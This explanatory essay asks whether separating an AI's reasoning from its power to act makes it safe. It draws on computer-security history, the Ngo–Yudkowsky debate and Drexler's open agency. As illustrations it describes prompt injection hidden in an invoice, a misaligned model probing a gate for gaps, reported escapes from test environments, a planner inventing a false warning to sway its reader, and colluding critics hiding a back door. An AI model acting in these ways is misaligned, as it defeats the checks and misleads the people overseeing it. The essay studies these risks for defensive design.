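# Is separating intelligence from execution enough to make powerful AI safe?

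## What it means to separate intelligence from execution

Separating intelligence from execution means building an AI system so that the part that reasons and proposes actions cannot carry them out itself. That power belongs to a separate program, a second model or a person. The idea comes from computer security, and engineers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that can call software tools. Some authors say the separation makes even a very capable model safe to use. Others say it is a minimum requirement, and that a system can meet it and still do serious harm.

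Suppose an AI assistant handles the bills of a small building firm. It reads emailed invoices, works out what the firm owes to whom, and drafts bank transfers, but it cannot send them. A separate payment program checks each draft against the firm's rules, and money moves only if that program passes the draft on to the bank. Large American banks have begun to impose a similar separation. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that several of them decided in one week in October that outside AI agents may see customers' accounts but may not move money on their own. An earlier article, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), reported the view of two industry leaders that banks never built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

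### The parts, and one request passing through them

The assistant is the proposer, the AI model that produces plans, answers or requested actions. The payment program is the gate, which decides whether a proposal goes ahead. A person or another model could also be the gate. The gate follows a policy, the written rules for allowing or refusing proposals. The bank's payment system is the executor, which carries out what the gate allows. The boundary is a technical barrier around the proposer, such as a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) or network isolation, meant to ensure that the proposer can reach the outside world only through the gate.

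Suppose a timber supplier sends an invoice for £1,840. The proposer reads it and writes a request naming a payee, an account number and an amount. The firm's policy has three rules: the payee must be on the list of known suppliers, the account number must match the one on file, and anything above £2,000 goes to the owner for a decision. The gate finds that the request satisfies all three and hands it to the executor, which pays. If the account number had not matched, the gate would have refused the request and no money would have moved. The boundary prevents the proposer from paying the supplier any other way, because the proposer has no bank password and its machine has no connection to the bank.

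*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes how the gate works. Let *s* be the current state of everything the policy depends on, and *t* the action the agent proposes. The gate pauses the action, computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), and applies the policy Π, which maps each state to Allow or Block. If the result is Allow, the action goes ahead; if it is Block, the gate discards *s′*, keeps *s*, and returns an explanation to the agent so that it can try something else. Because Π evaluates states rather than isolated actions, it can catch a series of £1,900 payments that each fall under the limit, but only if *s* includes the running total.

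### Where the design comes from

The US Air Force faced the underlying problem around 1970, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed what security engineers still call a reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three conditions. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on a check that an intruder can alter. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works.

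These conditions are hard to meet. Anderson applied them to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still lists the same three conditions in nearly the same words. With AI agents, the second condition can fail in a new way. As *Kairos* (2026) points out, a monitor placed where the agent calls its tools can check only the actions the agent declares. If the agent is allowed to run a script, the script's actions can escape the check.

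A related principle is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) applies this principle by leaving file-writing tools out of the list an agent receives, so that the agent cannot attempt to write files. The reasoning is specific to language models. A model that sees a dangerous tool on its list can argue for using it and probe the permission rules for edge cases.

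The closest ancestor of the AI designs is privilege separation, which Provos, Friedl and Honeyman built into OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, and described in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). The OpenSSH server had needed full control of the machine throughout every session, so a bug almost anywhere in its code could give an attacker that control. Privilege separation split the server into an unprivileged process that handles network communication and a privileged process, called the monitor, that validates each request and carries out those it allows. The unprivileged process has no access to the password file or the server's private key, so it must request password checks and signatures from the monitor. The set of valid requests changes as the login proceeds, and the monitor shuts the session down if it receives an invalid one.

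After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without privilege. Provos and colleagues reviewed OpenSSH's past security holes and showed that the new design would have contained them. One was in an outside compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it. The split barely slowed logins, which took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker has taken complete control of the unprivileged process, and examine what the attacker can do next. This assumption is attractive for AI safety because nobody can yet inspect a model and certify its intentions. *Parallax* (2026) and *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) are two of the recent designs that take the same approach to agents. But Provos and colleagues also note that an attacker can still send malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in the monitor, and can still abuse any power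 the program legitimately needs. The second gap is fairly small for a login program, since the only powers left after login are those the user already had. It is large for the firm's assistant, which needs the power to get bills paid and could use it to get the wrong bill paid.

### The claim that separation is enough

*How to Control AI Safely Without Limiting Its Capability*, a December 2025 essay published under the name Zaibc, presents the boldest version of the case.

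1. Most people assume that smarter systems are more dangerous, so that safety has to be paid for in capability. Zaibc accepts the correlation and disputes the cause. The danger comes from coupling: reasoning, goal formation and execution sit so close together that any mistake passes straight into the world.
2. Rules, rewards and objectives cannot cure this while they sit inside the reasoning process. A system that reasons deeply will in time build models in which its original rules look incomplete, ambiguous or obsolete, and enforcement then collapses.
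3. In a coupled system, then, more intelligence does mean more risk, because nothing stands between exploring an idea and committing to it.
4. The remedy is two layers. The reasoning layer is free to explore anything and carries no safety requirements, since nothing in it can act. The execution layer invents nothing and optimises nothing. It only selects, asking whether an action is reversible and whether it fits with long-term stability, and it is deliberately slow and hard to override.
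5. A system that cannot act on its own hypotheses does not become more dangerous as it becomes more intelligent. Even a proposal to modify itself is just another idea for the execution layer to judge. In Zaibc's words, "Capability can grow without authority growing alongside it."

The first and third steps are persuasive as an account of mistakes, since a bad idea that has to wait for inspection does less damage than one that takes effect at once. The problem is the execution layer. Zaibc says the essay offers a diagnostic and not an implementation, but its conclusion depends on the missing implementation. Deciding whether an action is reversible, or whether it serves long-term stability, takes a good deal of reasoning, and according to the second step, a system that reasons will reinterpret any rules it is given. Zaibc answers that the layer's authority comes from an internal structure "that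 the system cannot coherently reject", because reckless expansion is irrational under every consistent model. The essay does not prove this large claim about what all sufficiently rational minds would conclude. The claim also makes the safeguard depend on the system's own reasoning. The OpenSSH monitor, by contrast, works because the operating system keeps two processes apart, whatever either of them computes.

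Like Zaibc, the engineer Eric Drexler holds in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can use AI smarter than themselves without having to trust it. The claim that separating intelligence from execution is enough therefore does not depend on Zaibc's theory of the execution layer, and might hold with a better gate even if that theory fails.

### A floor, or an expense

The floor view is that every powerful system needs the separation, but that having it does not make a system safe. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

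*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that separation is necessary because of correlated failure. If a system judges its own behaviour and the system drifts, its judgment drifts too. Sawaf compares the auditing of companies and the approval of medicines, where the law separates the judge from the judged, and concludes that adequate governance requires structural separation. This requires more than a payment program between an assistant and a bank, since Sawaf wants the judging layer outside the control of the company that runs the model. In TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution*, Varun Raj, a cloud and AI engineer, reaches the more modest conclusion that businesses need the separation before they can run such systems with confidence.

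Raj's article also gives a reason to think separation falls short, which is that each step an agent takes can be valid and permitted while the sequence as a whole drifts away from what the organisation wanted. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of checks can certify every dimension of an agent's safety, because the necessary information becomes available at different stages of execution. Sawaf adds that threats range from harm to one user, through deliberate misuse, to action no human has authorised, and that a safeguard which works at one point on that range can't be assumed to work at another.

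Earlier writers on computer security worried about minimum requirements in general. Anderson thought an earlier official study of computer security might have done harm because it specified criteria that were necessary but not sufficient. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers who look only at protection mechanisms, especially those that no attack could break even in principle, may come to trust the whole system too much. For example, a firm that has installed a perfect payment gate may stop asking who can edit the supplier file.

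A third view is that the separation may be unnecessary, or that its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. If a model reliably does what its users want, a gate will mostly delay good proposals and occasionally refuse one. The strength of this argument depends on how anyone would establish that the model is that reliable, and on how much delay and effort the gate adds. The OpenSSH monitor added a few milliseconds, whereas a person who reads every transfer adds minutes, which gives organisations trying to work faster a constant reason to remove the check. The argument looks strong for minor, reversible actions such as renaming a file, but weak for an irreversible payment, where one failure can outweigh years of saved time and even a well-meaning assistant can act on a good forgery.

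### Enough against what?

Anderson observed that the commercial computers of 1972 had controls, but their designers had assumed a benign environment and built the controls to contain accidents. People arguing about AI often blur the same difference between accidents and deliberate attacks, and it helps to distinguish honest error, outside attack and a misaligned model.

Honest mistakes are the easiest to contain. If the assistant misreads £1,840 as £18,400, for example, the £2,000 rule sends the request to the owner. Such mistakes are not designed to exploit the gate's weaknesses. If the assistant makes a mistake in one request in a hundred, and the gate misses one mistake in a hundred, then about one payment in ten thousand goes wrong, which a firm might reasonably consider sufficient.

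An outside attacker tries to steer the model toward a chosen result, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads. For example, an invoice might include white text on a white background stating that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant may then propose exactly what the attacker wants, and the gate has to stop it without relying on the assistant's judgment. *Agenra* (2026) is a gate designed to block violations of its policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The OpenSSH results are encouraging here too, though OpenSSH had the advantage of a short list of requests that a program could check exactly.

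A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, and it writes every proposal the gate sees, so the arithmetic for honest error no longer applies. If the model can work out which one per cent of harmful requests the gate misses, it can propose only those. It may not even need to know which they are. If the gate has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of missing each bad request, 200 attempts give an 87 per cent chance that at least one gets through. What happens after a refusal therefore matters a good deal. The OpenSSH monitor ends the session at the first invalid request. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* sends back structured feedback, which helps an honest model correct itself but would also reveal the gate's rules to a hostile one. Zaibc concludes that danger will not grow with intelligence at all, even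 when the model is misaligned. That conclusion needs much stronger evidence than a record of contained accidents.

### Three routes to harm

Even with the separation, harm can occur if the gate lets something harmful through, the boundary fails, or output the system is permitted to produce causes harm.

A gate can work perfectly and still pass something harmful. *Agenra* acknowledges that the monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy, and that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor correctly follows its instruction to look the address up. In the building firm, a fraudster who gets a false account number into the supplier file can get a forged invoice through the gate, because the invoice now matches the record. A different kind of check helps. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan industrial maintenance, tests whether a proposed value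 is physically consistent with a model of the machine, whereas most monitors check where the value came from. The two methods reject different requests, and a designer can run both, but each still checks only what its policy covers.

When the boundary fails, the quality of the gate doesn't matter, because the assistant can act without going through it. For example, it might find a bank password in an old email and use it directly. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Sancho, 2026) discusses two recent incidents in which models got out of their test environments, one reportedly by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability and the other through a configuration error. Sancho concludes that authority has replaced intelligence as the main security question, which sounds close to Zaibc's conclusion. But the vulnerability case is evidence against Zaibc, because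 finding an unknown flaw takes skill. A stronger model may escape a boundary that contains a weaker one, so in that respect danger does grow with capability.

The remaining route runs through the people who read the proposer's output, so it stays open even if the gate's software has no flaws and the boundary has no holes. A proposer has to output something to be useful, even if it only writes plans for people to follow. The assistant could tell the owner that the timber supplier has changed banks and will sue unless the firm updates its records today. The message breaks no rule, and the owner, who is allowed to edit the supplier file, makes the change. Zaibc's reasoning layer has no safety requirements, on the ground that nothing in it can act, but a message that changes what a person does still affects the world. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a version of this problem in 1975, when they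 asked how to control information after its release, as when a client wants to stop a tax adviser from passing income figures to a mailing-list firm. They found that few systems attempted this and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

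## A system that can only write plans: the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In the strictest form of separation, the proposer has no tools and can only write text. A person reads it, and nothing further happens unless that person acts on it, so the person is both gate and executor. People proposed such systems well before language models could do much useful work, and the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about them at length in 2021.

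### Oracles and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, and worried that a far more capable system could steer the future towards flawed goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than a system free to act, but still potentially dangerous.

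In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed tool AI, which he considered a different idea. He then helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the risks of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

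Karnofsky said that a tool and an agent differ in one step. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action. The tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including the chosen action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out.

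Karnofsky thought earlier writers had pictured an oracle as an agent locked in a box, with a goal of its own and people holding it in by force. A tool, in his view, would have no overarching goal. It might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone. One objection was that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could report what data would help and let people decide. Developers could later drop particular steps of human review for data collection as experience gave them confidence in those steps.

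Yudkowsky objected that the summary was much harder to produce than it sounded. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a tree of billions of continuations, so any explanation a person can read leaves out nearly all of it. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, people may be unable to check for themselves how the protein will fold. Some part of the system has to choose what to tell the user by some standard. If that standard is how well things turn out after the user reads the explanation, a false explanation can score higher than a true one. Google Maps avoids this problem because a route is short and the driver can see where it goes.

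### Can a system be brilliant and want nothing?

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky held two long typed conversations, which Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderated. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any of his points as his main argument, because he had chosen them to answer Ngo's questions and would have made different points to a different opponent.

Yudkowsky expected that once a few groups had built an AI that could destroy the world if scaled up, many others would be able to do the same within three months to two years. He thought someone would have to use an early system to do something large enough to prevent that, which he called a pivotal act. So whenever Ngo described a weaker and safer system, Yudkowsky asked what anyone could accomplish with it, since a safe system that couldn't perform a pivotal act wouldn't solve the problem.

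Ngo distinguished between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world. He thought a system trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, because training would do little to build it. He considered humans a poor guide to AI because evolution selected them for survival and social competition, and hardly at all for success at science. It might therefore be much easier to build an AI that equals Einstein at physics than one that equals him at seizing power, and people could ask the first kind questions fairly safely. As evidence, Ngo cited GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals.

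Yudkowsky replied, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." If a powerful misaligned mind can start dangerous chains of events through its output, it is dangerous even if a programmer describes its task as intellectual. He also doubted that the skills needed for planning can be separated from those needed for acting. It is very hard, he said, to build a system that is good at driving red cars but could not, with a few alterations, drive blue ones, because training finds such similar patterns for both. A mathematician picks subgoals and works towards them, and a machine that learns to do that in a general way could apply the same skill to people.

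Yudkowsky made an exception for a system that only outputs machine-checkable proofs, which he thought might be much easier to make safe. He said science is harder for three reasons. People have to understand and judge the results. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it must model that world. And designing an experiment is a kind of planning, since it means searching for actions that have particular consequences. Ngo answered that these are matters of degree, and that a file of results from a particle collider is very different from what an AI would see and hear through a body it controls. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only studied data it had not helped produce would lack one dangerous property, but he could not think of a pivotal act that required only such an AI.

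The comparison with cars is about capability. A chauffeur who drives the red car could also drive the neighbour's blue one, but chooses not to. To show that nearby skills would lead to disaster, Yudkowsky also had to argue that training wouldn't determine what an AI uses them for. Ngo had suggested that a lot of data rewarding obedience might make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in people. Yudkowsky compared obedience to maximising genetic fitness, which people have no instinct to do even though evolution selected for it. Evolution produced creatures that want food, sex and status instead. He argued that optimising hard for one thing produces a creature that pursues things that went along with it in training.

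Ngo replied that nobody could have made our ancestors aim for genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI could have a concept of obedience. That is a fair reply to the evolution analogy, but it doesn't settle which of several concepts training would teach the AI to act on. "Do what people want" and "do what makes people give a high rating" lead to the same behaviour in most of the cases a trainer will see.

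### The planner that only writes things down

In the second conversation, Ngo argued for separation by describing a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked where the extra safety would come from. If a superintelligence designs a molecular machine, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email, because that person has no idea what the sequence will do.

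This is a strong objection to relying on human approval when the reviewers cannot evaluate the plans. It applies less to a plan for reorganising a timber yard, which the owner can follow line by line.

Ngo then refined the proposal to a planner that receives a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, and returns a plan that would work there. Such a system would reason about how to reach goals without trying to reach one in its own surroundings. Yudkowsky accepted that this was coherent and would be somewhat less dangerous. But he doubted that ordinary training would produce exactly that, and he pointed out that anyone could describe the actual world to the planner as the hypothetical situation. Soares noted that the planner still only outputs descriptions of plans, while an agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that the planner "is only one line of outer shell command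 away" from the dangerous system.

One reader of the published debate found Yudkowsky's remark unpersuasive. The reader wrote that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing somebody, but people who understand guns can explain which operations are deadly and why, and Yudkowsky gave no such explanation. The criticism is sound if the remark is meant to prove that a planner will do harm while it remains a planner. If the remark is a warning about how little work it takes to turn a planner into an agent, it needs no further explanation, because adding the missing line of code is how the planner becomes an agent.

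Ngo also asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system which designs molecular machines and spends 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finishes the thought. The arithmetic supports him, because the danger depends on the absolute amount of thinking. If a planner examines ten million possibilities, 1 per cent is a hundred thousand, far more than a human conspirator ever considers. But his answer assumes that the 1 per cent is aimed at harm. A planner might instead spend it on wording its advice so that a busy reader will accept it, which is closer to what Ngo had described.

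Yudkowsky denied that the two shares would be separate parts of the machine. He argued that for a system that selects outputs by their results, persuading the reader and solving the problem are both just ways for an output to lead to a result. When Ngo summarised him as holding that no training method could produce the 99-to-1 planner, Yudkowsky replied that he meant the methods people come up with first, in the short time available, will not produce it.

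### One aim, two ways of scoring a plan

Readers continued the argument in the comments, debating whether separating writing plans from executing them makes AI safe. One side said that the separation is an illusion, because it just makes the human reader part of the hardware that executes the plan. They argued that a system that models people well enough can act through them much as it would act through robot arms. The other side expected that if you asked for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, it would begin, "Step 1: Manipulate human operator," and you would stop reading and not carry it out.

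The first side answered that no competent planner would produce that text. If reading the plan would make it fail, a system that can predict this will write something else. The second side replied that this assumes the point in dispute, that the planner takes the effects of displaying its output into account. A search through possible plans can evaluate each one by what would happen if somebody carried it out, without considering the effects of somebody seeing it.

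To illustrate the difference, suppose the owner of the building firm from the previous section asks for a plan to cut the timber bill. Plan A moves the account to a cheaper mill, sets out the risks honestly, and would save £9,000 a year. Plan B moves it to a different mill and would save £7,000 a year, but it opens with a false warning that the present supplier is about to go bankrupt. The owner would have a 60 per cent chance of adopting plan A if shown it, but a 95 per cent chance of adopting plan B if shown that instead, because of the warning.

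The saving if the firm carries out plan *p* is *v*(*p*), and the chance that the owner adopts the plan after reading it is *q*(*p*). A planner that scores plans by what happens if the firm carries them out uses *v*(*p*) alone. It ranks plan A above plan B, by £9,000 to £7,000, and the false warning in B adds nothing to B's score. A planner that scores plans by what happens if the owner sees them uses *q*(*p*) × *v*(*p*), assuming that a rejected plan saves nothing. It ranks B above A, by £6,650 to £5,400, because of the false warning. Both planners have the same permissions, and neither can touch the firm's accounts, so a gate that controls only what a planner can do would treat them alike.

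So a plan-writer need not be manipulative, as the second side of the comment exchange argued, but the first side was right that removing its power to act does not prevent it from being so. Which of the two planners a developer gets depends on training. If developers reward plans that sound effective, however unpleasant, they get plans nobody will use. Rewarding the plans that people approve means training on *q*(*p*), which again favors plan B over plan A. Ngo had foreseen this problem when Yudkowsky asked him to guess his answer. He suggested that feedback on plans trains a system to write plans that receive good feedback, which may differ from writing good plans.

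One commenter proposed testing a plan for manipulation by checking whether seeing it makes the reader more favourable, on average, to later plans. The test would catch some slow attempts to win a reader over, but it would also flag honest plans that work, since people rightly trust an adviser more after good advice. And a system that applies the test to its own drafts has to predict how readers will react to them, which is the ability a manipulative planner would need.

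### Danger in the plan itself

Yudkowsky maintained that most of the danger would remain even if training somehow produced only the first kind of planner, which gives no weight to its readers' reactions, because the plans would still have to work. Soares explained the reasoning in notes after the conversation. A plan that makes whoever follows it rich in almost any circumstances must include ways of noticing obstacles and getting round them, such as methods for finding and exploiting a competitor's psychological weak points. The plan contains those methods whether a person, a program or a time machine produced it, and their effectiveness doesn't guarantee that they are aimed at something the reader would want.

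For a version of this in the timber example, suppose plan C saves £12,000 a year by switching to untreated wood. The plan contains no lies. If the owner forgot to mention that the buildings should not rot, and the planner therefore scores plans only by savings, plan C comes first. Inspection works well here, because any builder would see the problem at once and reject the plan.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised dialogue between its author and the researcher John Wentworth, explains why inspection might work less well on harder problems. It considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to succeed. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring a lot of resources and power, since those help with almost anything, and most ways of acquiring them are unfriendly to human values. According to the dialogue,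 readers who try to discard the bad plans may be unable to tell which ones are bad, and they may have to get through an enormous number before they reach a good one.

The problems raised in these two answers make each other worse. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is good, and that a careful reader accepts every good plan and wrongly accepts only 1 per cent of the bad ones. The reader then accepts one good plan and about ten bad ones, so about 91 per cent of the accepted plans are bad. If half the plans are good, only about 1 per cent of the plans the same reader accepts are bad. In the dialogue, Wentworth complains that people picture the second case, in which an oracle offers a hundred plans and perhaps half are reasonable. The dialogue contains no measurements to support its claim that the first case is nearer the truth, and a planner trained on human examples does not draw its plans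 at random from all possible plans.

Ngo replied to the dialogue by substituting other tasks for the cancer cure. The same argument would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. It fails for chess, where programs search for winning plans every day without harming anyone. Ngo was willing to grant that it holds for taking over the galaxy. If so, the danger must begin somewhere between the two, and the dialogue does not explain where.

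One person's explanation was that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world, which would make the Riemann hypothesis safe and the company dangerous. Another person thought that a system able to outwit business rivals is close to realising that it could outwit people in general. Ngo accepted that entanglement matters, but asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at twice or ten times that level. Nobody gave a principled answer. The argument about dangerous plans therefore gives good reason to expect a limit somewhere, but is little help in judging whether a particular system has reached it.

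In a later conversation, Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, debated how capable a system that only writes plans could be before it became dangerous. Shah thought that limiting a system to plans raises the level of intelligence at which catastrophe becomes possible, because a plan that caused human extinction would have to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out did not realise where it led. He thought there was a substantial chance that this would be enough protection until AI had made the world safer. Yudkowsky replied that if the plans are powerful enough for humans to save the world with them, having humans carry them out is not significantly safer, and if they are too weak to have large effects, the system is no more useful than a rock. He gave the example of instructions for building molecular machinery, which might run to megabytes that no human could check.

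Yudkowsky's reply depends on his assumption about pivotal acts. Most of the things people want plans for lie between the rock and the world-saving machine, and someone who doesn't believe that a single feat must save the world has reason to care about all of them. Shah's point holds in that range, since a reader who understands the subject will catch some harmful plans that an automatic executor would have carried out. The protection is weakest for pivotal acts, where the stakes in the debate were highest. Ngo also noted that plenty of people would willingly carry out a destructive plan, so the protection can fail even when the machine deceives no one.

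### How far can text move people?

In 2021, both sides argued about manipulation from first principles. Researchers have since measured a modest form of it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants stated how much they agreed with a political position before and after talking with a language model instructed to persuade them. The study covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

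The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Special training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both made more difference than model size or tailoring the message to the individual. In one training method, the model drafted several replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This is the second kind of scoring from the timber example, applied to political opinions. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, as we would expect from the example.

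This is good evidence that selecting text for its effect on readers influences them and can make the text less accurate. But it falls far short of what Yudkowsky feared. A participant can change a survey answer without effort or consequence, while carrying out a harmful plan takes effort, usually involves other people, and gives everyone time to reconsider. The participants also had no particular reason to be on guard, unlike an engineer reviewing a plan from a system that might be misaligned. And the models were instructed to persuade, so the experiment didn't test whether a planner would manipulate people without being asked.

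The experiment may understate the risk in other respects. Each participant had a brief conversation with a stranger. The owner of the building firm might take advice from the same assistant every day for years, most of it excellent, and would have practical reasons to stop checking it. A planner also needs to persuade only whoever holds the authority, while the study reports averages over thousands of people.

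### What has happened to the expectations of 2021

Ngo expected that AI could do intellectual work beyond the best humans before it became capable of taking over the world. His prediction has held for mathematics. AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, and no catastrophe followed. But this does little to favor his view over Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was the most likely field for a machine to surpass people without becoming dangerous.

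Yudkowsky suspected that simply making models like GPT-3 larger would not lead to general intelligence. One reason was that GPT-3 could not use extra computing time to search more deeply, as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero could. He expected the truly dangerous systems to be ones that become more capable when given more computing time. Language models have since gained this ability, because developers now train them to reason at length before answering, and more reasoning generally gives better answers. He was right that this ability would matter, but probably wrong to expect that systems with it would look very different from GPT-3, since the leading models are its direct descendants. He said at the time that he could be wrong about this.

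His comparison with red and blue cars has held up well as a claim about capability. The strongest models can each do mathematics, write programs and talk to people, and the persuasion experiment included ordinary general-purpose models. The comparison is not much help in judging whether a model that can manipulate its users is disposed to do so.

Ngo imagined an AI that is very good at experiments lasting hours or days, but loses track of what it is doing over a week or a month because nobody has trained it to keep going. AI systems have steadily become able to handle longer tasks, and now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is compatible with Ngo's view that staying on course is a separate skill that training has to supply. But it is a problem for any safety plan that depends on AI lacking that skill, since developers have strong commercial reasons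 to train it.

Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would by default be a tool has proved the least accurate. Today's agents are largely language models attached to a program that reads their text and runs the commands it contains, which is very nearly the extra line of code that Yudkowsky warned about. Ngo had also said he would be significantly less optimistic if language models could learn to reason only by first practising tasks in complex simulated environments. That is not quite what happened, because the models could reason a little before anyone trained them to act. But much of their later improvement has come from rewarding them for completing tasks, and a growing share of those tasks involve using tools.

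## Drexler's open agency: separate systems for proposing, judging and acting

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about a single system that writes plans for a person to judge without help. Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work of one powerful agent among many AI systems that compete with and criticise one another. People would have help in judging the plans and would make the important choices.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. AI can also develop new services, so the collection could come to do everything a general-purpose agent could, and improve quickly, without any one system rewriting itself. In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, he explained how people could organise such systems to carry out a large project. "Intelligence is a resource,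 not an entity" is the slogan of his retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

A single agent holds its goals and plans internally, where people may be unable to read them, and carries out the plans itself. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt. Several models write competing plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems criticise the plans, and still others carry out the chosen one in small steps. Drexler says any of these roles could go to an arbitrarily capable model, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence".

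### A water plant, role by role

Drexler thinks the arrangement best suits jobs that people already split among many specialists, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Suppose a town council wants a new drinking-water plant that can treat 10 million litres a day, and has £30 million and three years to build it.

In the design process that Drexler outlined in 2019, one system first talks with the clients and turns their wishes and sketches into a brief describing what they want. Another turns the brief into a technical specification. The council keeps the power to set the aims. Because the brief and the specification are both written down, the town's engineer can compare them and notice, for instance, that the specification omits the council's request that the plant keep running during a power cut.

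Several models then propose designs, simulate them, score them against the specification and drop the poor ones. The models can only write files, which contain drawings, cost estimates and the assumptions behind them. One design filters river water through membranes. Another pumps groundwater, which needs less treatment, and would cost £4 million less.

The critics are models from other developers, which score points for finding faults. One critic finds that the groundwater design takes its arsenic level from a single test well. Critics can object to a design but cannot approve or change it. The council receives every objection along with the proposer's answer.

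Only the council can choose a design and commit the money. It is advised by its engineers and by AI systems that explain the options. Drexler would have these advisers lay out several options with different costs, benefits and risks, because a single score cannot always capture people's preferences. The council picks the groundwater design on condition that contractors drill more test wells first, and it publishes its reasons.

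Specialised systems then carry out the work as a series of bounded tasks. One system has £50,000 and six weeks to arrange the wells. Another can later spend up to £400,000 on pumps from approved suppliers. A payment program blocks any payment outside those limits, and every order and test result is recorded. Separate monitoring systems compare the spending, schedule and water samples with the plan and report to the council, which can revise or stop the plan. If water from the new wells contains too much arsenic, the council can switch to the river design, having lost £50,000 and six weeks.

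The design models are proposers, and the council is the gate for the whole plan. The purchasing systems execute that plan, but each also proposes individual payments, with the payment program as the gate.

### Why Drexler would trust none of the components

Suppose the model that designs the plant's control software tries to hide a back door in it. The back door survives only if every critic either misses it or finds it and doesn't report it. Drexler expects this to be rare, mainly because it is hard for many systems to collude.

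*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* contains Drexler's analysis of collusion. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish a version of it around 1990. Collusion is easier when the participants are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier when it can succeed without everyone taking part. Drexler proposes reversing each of these conditions.

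At the water plant, the critics come from different developers and are rewarded for exposing faults. They cannot exchange messages with the designer, so they cannot agree on a deal. They keep no memory from one project to the next, so the designer cannot reward their silence later. The plot fails if even one critic reports the back door and the council believes it. Drexler adds that engineers would want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals and independent criticism improve the answers, and a model that stays fixed between jobs gives more consistent results.

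Besides preventing collusion, an open agency has to produce plans that people can read and work in steps small enough that a mistake in one of them is tolerable. Drexler thinks the components then only need to do roughly what people intend most of the time, because the arrangement can withstand their faults.

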